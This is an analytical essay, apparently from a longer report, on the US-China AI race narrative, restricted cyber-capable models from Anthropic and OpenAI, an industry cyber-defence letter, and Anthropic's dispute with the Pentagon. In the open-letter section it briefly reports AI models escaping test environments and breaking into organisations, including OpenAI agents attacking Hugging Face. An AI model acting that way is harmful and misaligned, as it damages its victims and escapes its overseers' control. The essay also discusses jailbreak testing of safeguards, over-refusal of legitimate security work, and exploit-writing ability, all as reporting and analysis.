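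This account probably overstates Washington's role. President Xi Jinping told China's leaders to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies in October 2018, four years before the chip controls. However, earlier that year the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts for several months, so Xi already had recent experience of depending on a rival.

### Would deregulation win the race?

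In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win the race, leaving aside whether the race is real. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments that adopt it plan to get ahead first and deal with the dangers later. The plan can work only if three assumptions are all true.

**The lead has to last.** Abiri argues that AI leads disappear within months. In a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the US had much more computing power and almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Like Arbel and Tokson, Abiri points out that knowledge leaks to rivals, for example when researchers change jobs. Falling costs also let followers achieve more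 with fewer resources. More recently, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14.

**The race argument assumes that safety rules slow developers enough to matter.** Abiri thinks good rules can speed companies up, because investors and customers dislike legal uncertainty. Much of the research cited for this is about environmental regulation, which has generally been found to have small effects on competitiveness. This is the least convincing part of Abiri's argument, because carmakers get years to adapt to a new emissions standard, while the leading AI developers are only a few months ahead. But there is also less to gain by protecting such a short lead.

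**Being first has to make the country safer overall.** Abiri argues that it would make the country less safe. Weak rules would help hackers and propagandists in the near term and later make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually people could lose control of the most advanced systems. A head start does have some value against hacking because it gives defenders time to patch, but only if the developer keeps attackers away from the model in the meantime. Deregulation might remove that kind of safeguard.

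### The story in the Senate, in California and at OpenAI

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how the story entered American lawmaking. The study covers six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then marked passages of one to six lines and grouped them into themes, looking for ideas about AI that witnesses and senators shared.

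Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies serve the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism". William Dally of Nvidia, for example, asked senators to weigh security concerns "against preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

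The study shows that both groups talked this way, but its evidence that senators took the idea from industry is much weaker. Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and before another of Leach's main industry examples, which comes from the fifth. Leach also quotes representative passages without counting how often each theme came up, so a reader cannot tell whether AI nationalism dominated the hearings or came up only occasionally.

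The campaign against California's SB 1047 used the story more directly. According to Transformer, the 2024 bill was the first American proposal to require safety testing of powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

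For that to be true, the required tests would have had to delay American developers by about as much as their lead over China, or drive them out of the market. Large developers were already running safety tests of their own, so the relevant burden was only what the bill added, which a slogan about China leaves out. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His stated objection was that it covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The China argument may have helped create opposition, but the veto does not show that it decided the outcome.

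OpenAI invoked China in support of every proposal in its March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, which mentions China more than 30 times by Transformer's count. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead of a patchwork of state laws.

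The link to China is stronger for some of these requests than for others. Computing power is one of America's clearest advantages, so more data centres would plausibly help preserve its lead. On copyright, OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would train on the material regardless, which is a reasonable point about competition but does not settle what writers and artists are owed. The case against state laws depends on how much they would slow developers down, a question the opponents of SB 1047 had skipped. OpenAI was responding to a White House request for ideas to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google and Anthropic used similar language in their replies.

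### The case for taking the race seriously

Two essays from 2024 make the best-known case for staying ahead of China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October.

Amadori and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such views. At some point, AI systems take over most of the research that improves AI. Whoever is ahead then pulls further ahead, because better AI does the research faster. The leader uses this advantage to develop new weapons, possibly including cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It can then disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them.

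This reasoning offers an answer to Abiri's evidence that leads disappear, because China closed the gap while people were still doing most of the research. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. That is why Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Nobody has yet seen such a runaway lead, but Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that using AI agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the process.

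Aschenbrenner also defended racing on safety grounds. He argued that a country with a "healthy lead" can use part of it to make AI safe, while one that is only just ahead cannot stop without risking its lead. Under his plan, once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting common safety rules.

Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying its rivals the best chips. The coalition would use its superior armed forces and the economic benefits of AI to win other countries over to democracy. At best, Amodei wrote, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

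Several facts support taking China seriously as a competitor, whatever one thinks of superintelligence. Xi called AI a "strategic technology" in April 2025 and told officials to master advanced chips. When China issued its rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a proposed licensing requirement that might have slowed its companies. Its best models are only months behind the best American ones, and its state-sponsored hackers have already used Claude Code in their attacks. An intelligence service could immediately use a model that is better at finding exploits, whether or not AGI is near.

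The case for worrying about losing a lead over China is stronger than the plan for using one. Rendall and colleagues point out that China might attack before the United States gained a decisive advantage, and that a dictator in Washington could also use that advantage. Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on a government willing to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, a claim people have long debated.

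### Who benefits, and whether it is true

Most people who promote the race narrative have something to gain from it. Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese competition while winning Pentagon contracts. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

None of this shows that the warnings are false. Anthropic's Amodei has said that selling advanced chips to China means "mortgaging our future as a country". Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's interests, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. They cannot both be right about chip sales, but pointing out that each is self-interested does not help to choose between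 them.

A speaker's self-interest matters when the speaker is the main source of the evidence. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had inside information and stood to profit from rivalry, and that exaggerated foreign threats. Altman's 2017 warning about a Chinese project deserved suspicion for this reason, and the way to test it was to look for the project. Claims that outsiders can check by measurement, such as how far Chinese models lag, require much less trust in the speaker.

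Critics of the race narrative have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also financed some of the think tanks behind Biden's chip policy. In September 2026 the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which Chinese experts urge Washington to stop treating AI as a winner-takes-all contest. Beijing would gain if Washington relaxed its chip controls, but the experts could still be right that winning the race would not protect anyone from the risks of AI.

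## Restricted cyber models and the charge of selling fear

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the company would not put it on general sale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, although OpenAI offers restricted cyber models too. A restricted release limits a model to vetted customers to reduce the risk of misuse. It is a safety measure, but it also advertises the model's power, so the restriction alone does not show the company's motive.

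### The releases of 2026

OpenAI moved first with a pilot programme, launched on 5 February and described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), in which people who proved their identity met fewer refusals. AI models often refuse legitimate security work because a request to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an intruder. Security teams that needed more permissive models could ask for an invitation to use them. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work.

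Anthropic's announcement of 7 April was much larger in scale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

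Over the following months the two companies released a series of models with different rules about who could use them:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber | The most thoroughly vetted defenders |
| Late April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Everyone, with safeguards |
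| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | Everyone, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
| 22 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | Vetted defenders |
| 10 August | OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users in a tier called Daybreak Red |
| November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Everyone, with safeguards |
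| November | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Security teams that apply and qualify |

### How far the rivals reacted to each other

OpenAI probably did not develop GPT-5.4-Cyber as a reply to Glasswing, although its announcement on 14 April, seven days after Glasswing, looks like one. OpenAI had already offered permissive models to invited teams in February, and GPT-5.4-Cyber was an existing model trained further to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives the company's own forthcoming models as the reason and does not mention Anthropic.

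The date is more open to suspicion because a company can move an announcement by a week much more easily than it can build a model. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it, and one of them, Microsoft, is a large investor in OpenAI. The wording of OpenAI's announcement suggests that it had its rival in mind. The company said that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

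OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in two stages, and said the May preview was meant to refuse less than GPT-5.5 without being much more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. The version for verified defenders wrote one but would not aim it at a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a test server.

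The full version in June was more capable as well. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the model turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of the tasks on a test called ExploitGym, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had supported the development of that test, and in May had pointed to Mythos Preview's leading score on it, so the rivals were competing on the same measure of hacking ability. But OpenAI had said in May, before Anthropic launched Mythos 5, that stronger cyber models would follow, so the rivalry may have affected how OpenAI presented the model more than what it built. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) noted that the update came while Anthropic was "in limbo" with the US government, which had restricted Anthropic's newest models. OpenAI therefore faced little competition for a while, whether or not it had planned this.

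Anthropic's June release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the most likely case of a rival affecting timing. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the cyber safeguards lifted. Fable has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and pass suspicious ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to sell models of this class to everyone, so the change in access rules followed its stated plan, but that plan had no date. By June, GPT-5.5, which had come close to Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, had been on general sale for almost seven weeks. Anthropic wrote that it had made the safeguards overly broad to release the model "both safely and quickly". It did not say why speed mattered. Competition is an obvious reason, but customer demand would be one even without a rival.

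When it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI cited complaints from security researchers. The company had created a test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of them and the new model 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused, for example, a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. A legitimate tester might need that tool, and so would a thief who wants to take over someone's accounts.

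Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders were meeting high refusal rates from all the leading labs. Caution can therefore lose a company customers, since a security team refused by one company's model can try another's. OpenAI had also shown restraint within the previous week or so by delaying a stronger model, Astra, over its hacking ability.

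By the autumn the two companies' access rules had become much alike. In October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. OpenAI had been sorting its users into tiers since April. The similarity does not prove imitation. Anthropic had mentioned a forthcoming verification programme in a footnote on 7 April, a week before OpenAI's expansion but two months after OpenAI's pilot. Both companies also needed an alternative to hand-picking partners, which does not work for thousands of customers.

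### Altman's accusation

Altman compared Anthropic's approach to telling people you have built a bomb and then offering to sell them a bomb shelter. The comparison has some merit, because Anthropic made both the model it warned about and the service it offered as protection. But it is unfair in that other developers were close behind, so software makers would have needed to fix flaws in their products even if Anthropic had never built Mythos Preview.

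Altman had a rival product and a competing view of who should get access, so his claim needs checking. The accusation also applies to his own company. OpenAI opened its August announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber by saying that attackers will use AI "at unprecedented speed and scale", added that defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare", and then introduced two tiers of its own products.

The accusation contains three claims: that Anthropic overstated the danger, that the warning brought it customers or prestige, and that Anthropic intended this. An accurate warning can still be good marketing, so a critic could drop the first claim and keep the other two. That complaint would be much milder, since companies that sell safety products, such as smoke alarms, also warn about the dangers those products address.

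### What testers and sceptics found

Anthropic's central claim was about Mythos Preview's ability. AISI and Epoch AI, neither of which sells the model, both found it well ahead of earlier models. Evidence from companies with access supports this. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. That was over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. These partners chose to work with Anthropic, but Mozilla is unlikely to have written fixes for flaws that did not exist.

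The progress report also allows a rough check on the model's judgement. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model quite often rated their severity too high. Anthropic projected from these rates that the model had found nearly 3,900 severe flaws in open-source code, which is right only if the unexamined flaws resemble the sample.

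The security company Aisle disputed how special Mythos Preview was. It gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and they recognised many of them too. This result is useful to anyone who already suspects a particular function, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which had to find the right few lines in a large program and then often built an exploit.

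The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that Mythos's superiority at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true". That seems wrong for April, given that Mythos Preview clearly beat the next-best model in AISI's tests. But Schneier was writing about the May report, and GPT-5.5 had been out for a month by then. Prominent security professionals made a similar point in June, when they asked the US government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, they accepted that the models could find flaws and write exploits, but said that other models could too. They had a reason to play down the danger because they wanted the models back, though Anthropic also had a reason to play it up.

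Schneier also complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 severe flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75, or 14%. In November, the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4% had been fixed. The two percentages may not cover the same kinds of flaw, so patching did not necessarily slow down, but the backlog had grown.

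Anthropic gave three explanations in May. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time was still left. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing the fixes. Many were also overwhelmed, and several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By November, the first explanation had become much weaker, at least for flaws reported in the spring or summer. The third is probably the most important, since most open-source maintainers are volunteers.

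A low repair rate weakens Anthropic's claim to be helping defenders much more than its claim that the danger is real. If thousands of the reports are correct and nobody has acted on them, attackers can still exploit those flaws, and someone with a similar model can find them. The low repair rate would undermine the warning only if maintainers had ignored the reports because the flaws were trivial. The reviewers' figures suggest that this is true of some reports.

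Anthropic defends the secrecy by saying that publishing the details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. Withholding them is standard practice in the industry. Anthropic did, however, publish cryptographic hashes of many findings. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document, and anyone who later sees the document can recompute it to confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic therefore cannot invent a finding afterwards and claim to have had it in April. Until it publishes the documents, though, outsiders cannot use the hashes to judge how serious the flaws are.

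Anthropic's description of what the model could do is mostly accurate, though it somewhat overstates severity. It is less clear that the model was too dangerous to sell. OpenAI put a model of similar ability on general sale within about two weeks, relying on safeguards and monitoring. On 22 May, with GPT-5.5 already public, Anthropic wrote that "no company—including Anthropic" had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Either OpenAI had taken a considerable risk or Anthropic had been more careful than it needed to be. The rise in AI-assisted attacks since September does not show which company was right, because cheap open models are partly responsible for it.

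### Prices, customers and a possible stock market listing

The warning brought attention. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims without checking them. The warning also attracted more partners. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in June that Anthropic was adding around 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The warning also gave Anthropic something to discuss with officials. Anthropic used the race narrative in its April launch announcement, calling the new capabilities another reason why the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

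It is harder to establish whether fear sold anything. If fear had let Anthropic charge more for restricted abilities, the models that had them should have cost more than the public ones. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens that a customer sends and $125 per million that the model writes. In June Anthropic priced Mythos 5 at $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5, which anyone could buy, so customers paid no premium for having the cyber safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the November model at $8 and $40. The price of Anthropic's most capable model, public or restricted, thus fell by about two-thirds in seven months.

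Sales can rise even as prices fall. Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be "very high", and initially offered it to subscribers at no extra cost for only two weeks because it was unsure it had enough computing capacity. But customers had plenty of reasons besides fear to want the model. The payments company Stripe said that Fable 5 had changed code throughout a 50-million-line program in a day, work that would have taken a team over two months. Total revenue doesn't show how many customers bought the model for that kind of work and how many bought it because of a frightening story about hacking. Cybersecurity companies' share prices are no better as evidence, because they might fall if investors expect Anthropic to take those companies' customers, or rise if investors expect more attacks and bigger security budgets.

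The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic much less than that, because credits are normally valued at the price a customer would have paid, and serving the model presumably costs less than its price. Split evenly among 50 organisations, the credits come to about $2 million each. The partners include some of the world's largest buyers of software, and they would have been using the model routinely by the time they had to pay for it. Many software companies recruit customers by offering free use first, which doesn't depend on fear. The $4 million in donations was cash that Anthropic could not expect back.

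Anthropic also sells protection to companies that cannot get Mythos. In the spring it released Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. OpenAI has a competing product, Codex Security. Both products are easier to sell when people worry about AI attacks. They also help fix flaws, apparently faster than the open-source effort does, because companies are repairing their own code and don't have to wait for a volunteer.

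TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the June launch came while Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing and calling for a worldwide mechanism to slow frontier AI development. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to look indispensable, and having banks and governments ask to use its model helps it do so. But it also has reason to keep quiet about dangers, because investors dislike products that a government might ban. Within days of the June launch, American export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings caused those controls, but a company that tells officials its product threatens national security risks prompting such restrictions.

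### Intent

Internal staff messages about the publicity value of a warning would be good evidence that Anthropic intended to profit from fear. Without them, outsiders have to judge from the company's behaviour. Anthropic published some figures that a marketing department would have preferred to leave out, such as the 75 patches and the share of flaws whose severity the model had overrated. It also gave up early sales of its best model. These choices make a purely cynical campaign unlikely, although Anthropic could have believed its warning and still welcomed the publicity.

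The speed of the reversal is the best evidence for the critics. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic went from finding no safeguards sufficient to a public release in less than three months. The gap was actually 18 days. Anthropic repeated on 22 May that no company had adequate safeguards, and on 9 June it declared its own robust enough for a general release.

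Anthropic's explanation is that it had been improving the safeguards since April, and it published test results in support. Outside hackers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would defeat the safeguards on any request, and found none. AISI, which had only a short time with the model, made progress towards one. In a partner's test, Fable 5 refused every harmful single request, including those that used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results are plausible grounds for a release, and safeguards can become adequate quite suddenly when the last component starts working. Still, the dates make it look as if Anthropic expected, when it made its statement in May, to solve the problem within weeks. It did say then that it hoped for a general release "in the near future", so readers had some warning.

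### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, published a joint warning. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months, and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely victims. TechInformed later put the number of signatories at about 150.

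Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, connects the warning with concern about AI models that had escaped from test environments and broken into several organisations. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that also signed the letter. OpenAI's agents had attacked it in July. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on American water systems in which the attackers had apparently used an AI-written script.

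The signatories had requests for four groups:

- Every organisation should treat cyber defence as an urgent matter for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and upgrade or replace insecure systems.
- Security and technology companies should test their defences against frontier models, share what they know about attackers, and help operators of critical infrastructure to install AI tools.
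- Governments should pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, coordinate the response to attacks, and speed up the growth of trusted access programmes.
- Frontier AI companies should provide access to models, "significant funding", training and practical help, and should report flaws privately and check that the fixes work.

Most of the letter's advice is sensible, and security officials have recommended much of it for years. But Axios noted that the letter contained no commitments, deadlines or specific investments. An AI company could sign the passage about significant funding and then spend nothing. Glasswing was a firmer commitment, since Anthropic had named a sum, a list of partners and a 90-day deadline for its first public report.

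The letter also contains no request that AI developers delay or withhold a dangerous model. It describes the spread of hacking ability as something that will happen anyway, "as models around the world become increasingly capable", although several signatories train those models. OpenAI had delayed Astra earlier that month, so the idea must have been familiar. There may be a good reason for the omission, since more than 100 companies would probably not have agreed on a release policy, and no promise by American firms would bind the Chinese developers of open-weight models. Still, the companies with the most control over the danger accepted no limit on themselves while asking everyone else to do more.

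Many of the recommendations would bring the signatories business. If governments pay for hospitals' cyber defence, the hospitals will buy much of it from security companies like CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which signed. Dell, Cisco, IBM and Oracle, which also signed, sell the sort of equipment and software organisations buy to replace old systems. "Trusted access" is the name of OpenAI's programme.

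Some signatories had signed commercial agreements with OpenAI shortly before. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), dated 10 August, OpenAI announced a larger partner programme in which security companies build its models into the products they sell. A day later, in *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), it announced that Amazon's cloud customers could use them too. SpecterOps (2026), a security company, said it signed because advanced AI needs to reach more defenders. It belongs to the partner programme, and OpenAI had quoted its chief technology officer praising GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also helped AISI build Zero Energy. SpecterOps gives away security tools and training, and it may have signed for exactly the reason it gave. Still, the overlap shows how few of the experts who assess these models have no business with the companies that make them.

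This account does less to explain why banks signed, because they would mostly pay for the extra security and benefit when attacks fail. Their signatures suggest that the concern was not limited to companies with something to sell. The signatories also predicted the rise in attacks that the NCSC has reported since September.

### Who decides who may defend themselves

Restricted release lets a private company decide who gets the best tools for finding flaws. Anthropic set the criteria for joining Glasswing, which began with some of the largest companies in the world. Their software runs on billions of devices, so fixing it first protects the most people. But this approach also meant that a large bank could search its systems with Mythos Preview while a small one had to wait, and attackers who cannot get into the large bank may well try the small one.

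OpenAI's main argument against Anthropic's approach is that "frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few," as it wrote in June. In its April action plan, OpenAI had predicted that they were unlikely to stay concentrated anyway. Anthropic signed the August letter, which includes the sentence "no single company should control the future."

OpenAI's system is more open at its lower tiers than at its higher ones. OpenAI recommends the Daybreak Blue tier to most defenders. Blue removes the automatic filters that block security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model still declines the most sensitive work. On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test around requests that its models tend to refuse, so most users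 would notice a smaller difference. Professional penetration testers, however, need Red access for nearly all such requests, and OpenAI decides who gets it. Customers of its partner companies benefit from the models only through those companies' products.

Restricted access also concentrates information. A security team that uses one of these models sends it details of its own or its clients' weaknesses. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping all such traffic for 30 days to detect misuse. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee viewed it. Without such records, a company would struggle to catch an attacker who spreads an operation over many innocent-looking requests. But the records would also be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic has since announced a system that keeps them on the customer's computers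 and runs the safety checks there.

The concentration is temporary for any one model, because open-weight developers have been catching up within about half a year. But it returns with each new model, and access is worth most in the months before others catch up. Wider access would shorten the wait for small hospitals and water companies, but it would also give attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to get access with false identities. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing. Such a body would have to decide whether a foreign bank or an allied country's security agency counts as a trusted defender. The companies already make such decisions. By June OpenAI had set up trusted access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and institutions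 of the European Union.

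## Governments as customers, regulators and rivals

The US government buys frontier models, can order a developer to withdraw one, and competes with other governments that want the same abilities. Developers face conflicting demands as a result, because a military customer wants a model that follows instructions without refusing, while a regulator worried about misuse wants safeguards that no user can get around. Anthropic clashed with Washington over both in 2026. In February the Defense Department objected that Anthropic's restrictions were too tight, and in June the Commerce Department acted because the company's safeguards had a flaw.

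### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was at first a satisfied customer. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, so the later dispute was not about hacking. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

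In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on weapons that choose targets on their own and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets on their own. He also noted that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have ruled out this kind of surveillance.

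On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had signed similar agreements in 2025, so the implied threat to replace Anthropic was credible. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

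Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label. He also barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Congress had created the label to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems, and according to Amodei no American company had ever received it.

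### What OpenAI accepted

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The talks had started earlier. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. They include a document about an expanded agreement that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, three weeks before the break with Anthropic.

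The same papers contain a clause under which OpenAI would supply national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language and the final contract omits it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. However, a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, and withdrew that confirmation only after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. In the version dated 27 February, the government has blacked out the whole relevant section. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the documents came from the Pentagon. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so even if it was only a draft, it shows what the Pentagon wanted.

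OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract permits "all lawful purposes", much the same wording that Anthropic had rejected. It bars the military from using OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but that clause does not restrict such use where none of these requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the department cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. It also says its models will run only on cloud servers, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. The cloud restriction is a real obstacle, though a weapon with a reliable data link could presumably take orders from a server.

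On 2 March OpenAI announced an addition to its contract that bans deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. This was close to the protection Amodei had wanted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that after critics questioned the deal, Altman approached Emil Michael, the under secretary who had also negotiated with Anthropic, to rework it. Anthropic's public refusal may therefore have helped OpenAI win the concession.

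OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, and it has a point about enforcement. According to Lin, Anthropic's limits were only written terms, because the company could neither see nor block the military's prompts. OpenAI says that it runs its own filters, can update them, and keeps staff with security clearances involved.

That arrangement makes the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic hard to understand. Michael had justified the label partly by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic had no technical means of changing a model it had already delivered, and the government later backed away from the argument. If OpenAI describes its contract accurately, the department let OpenAI keep more control over a working system than Anthropic ever had.

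### What refusing cost

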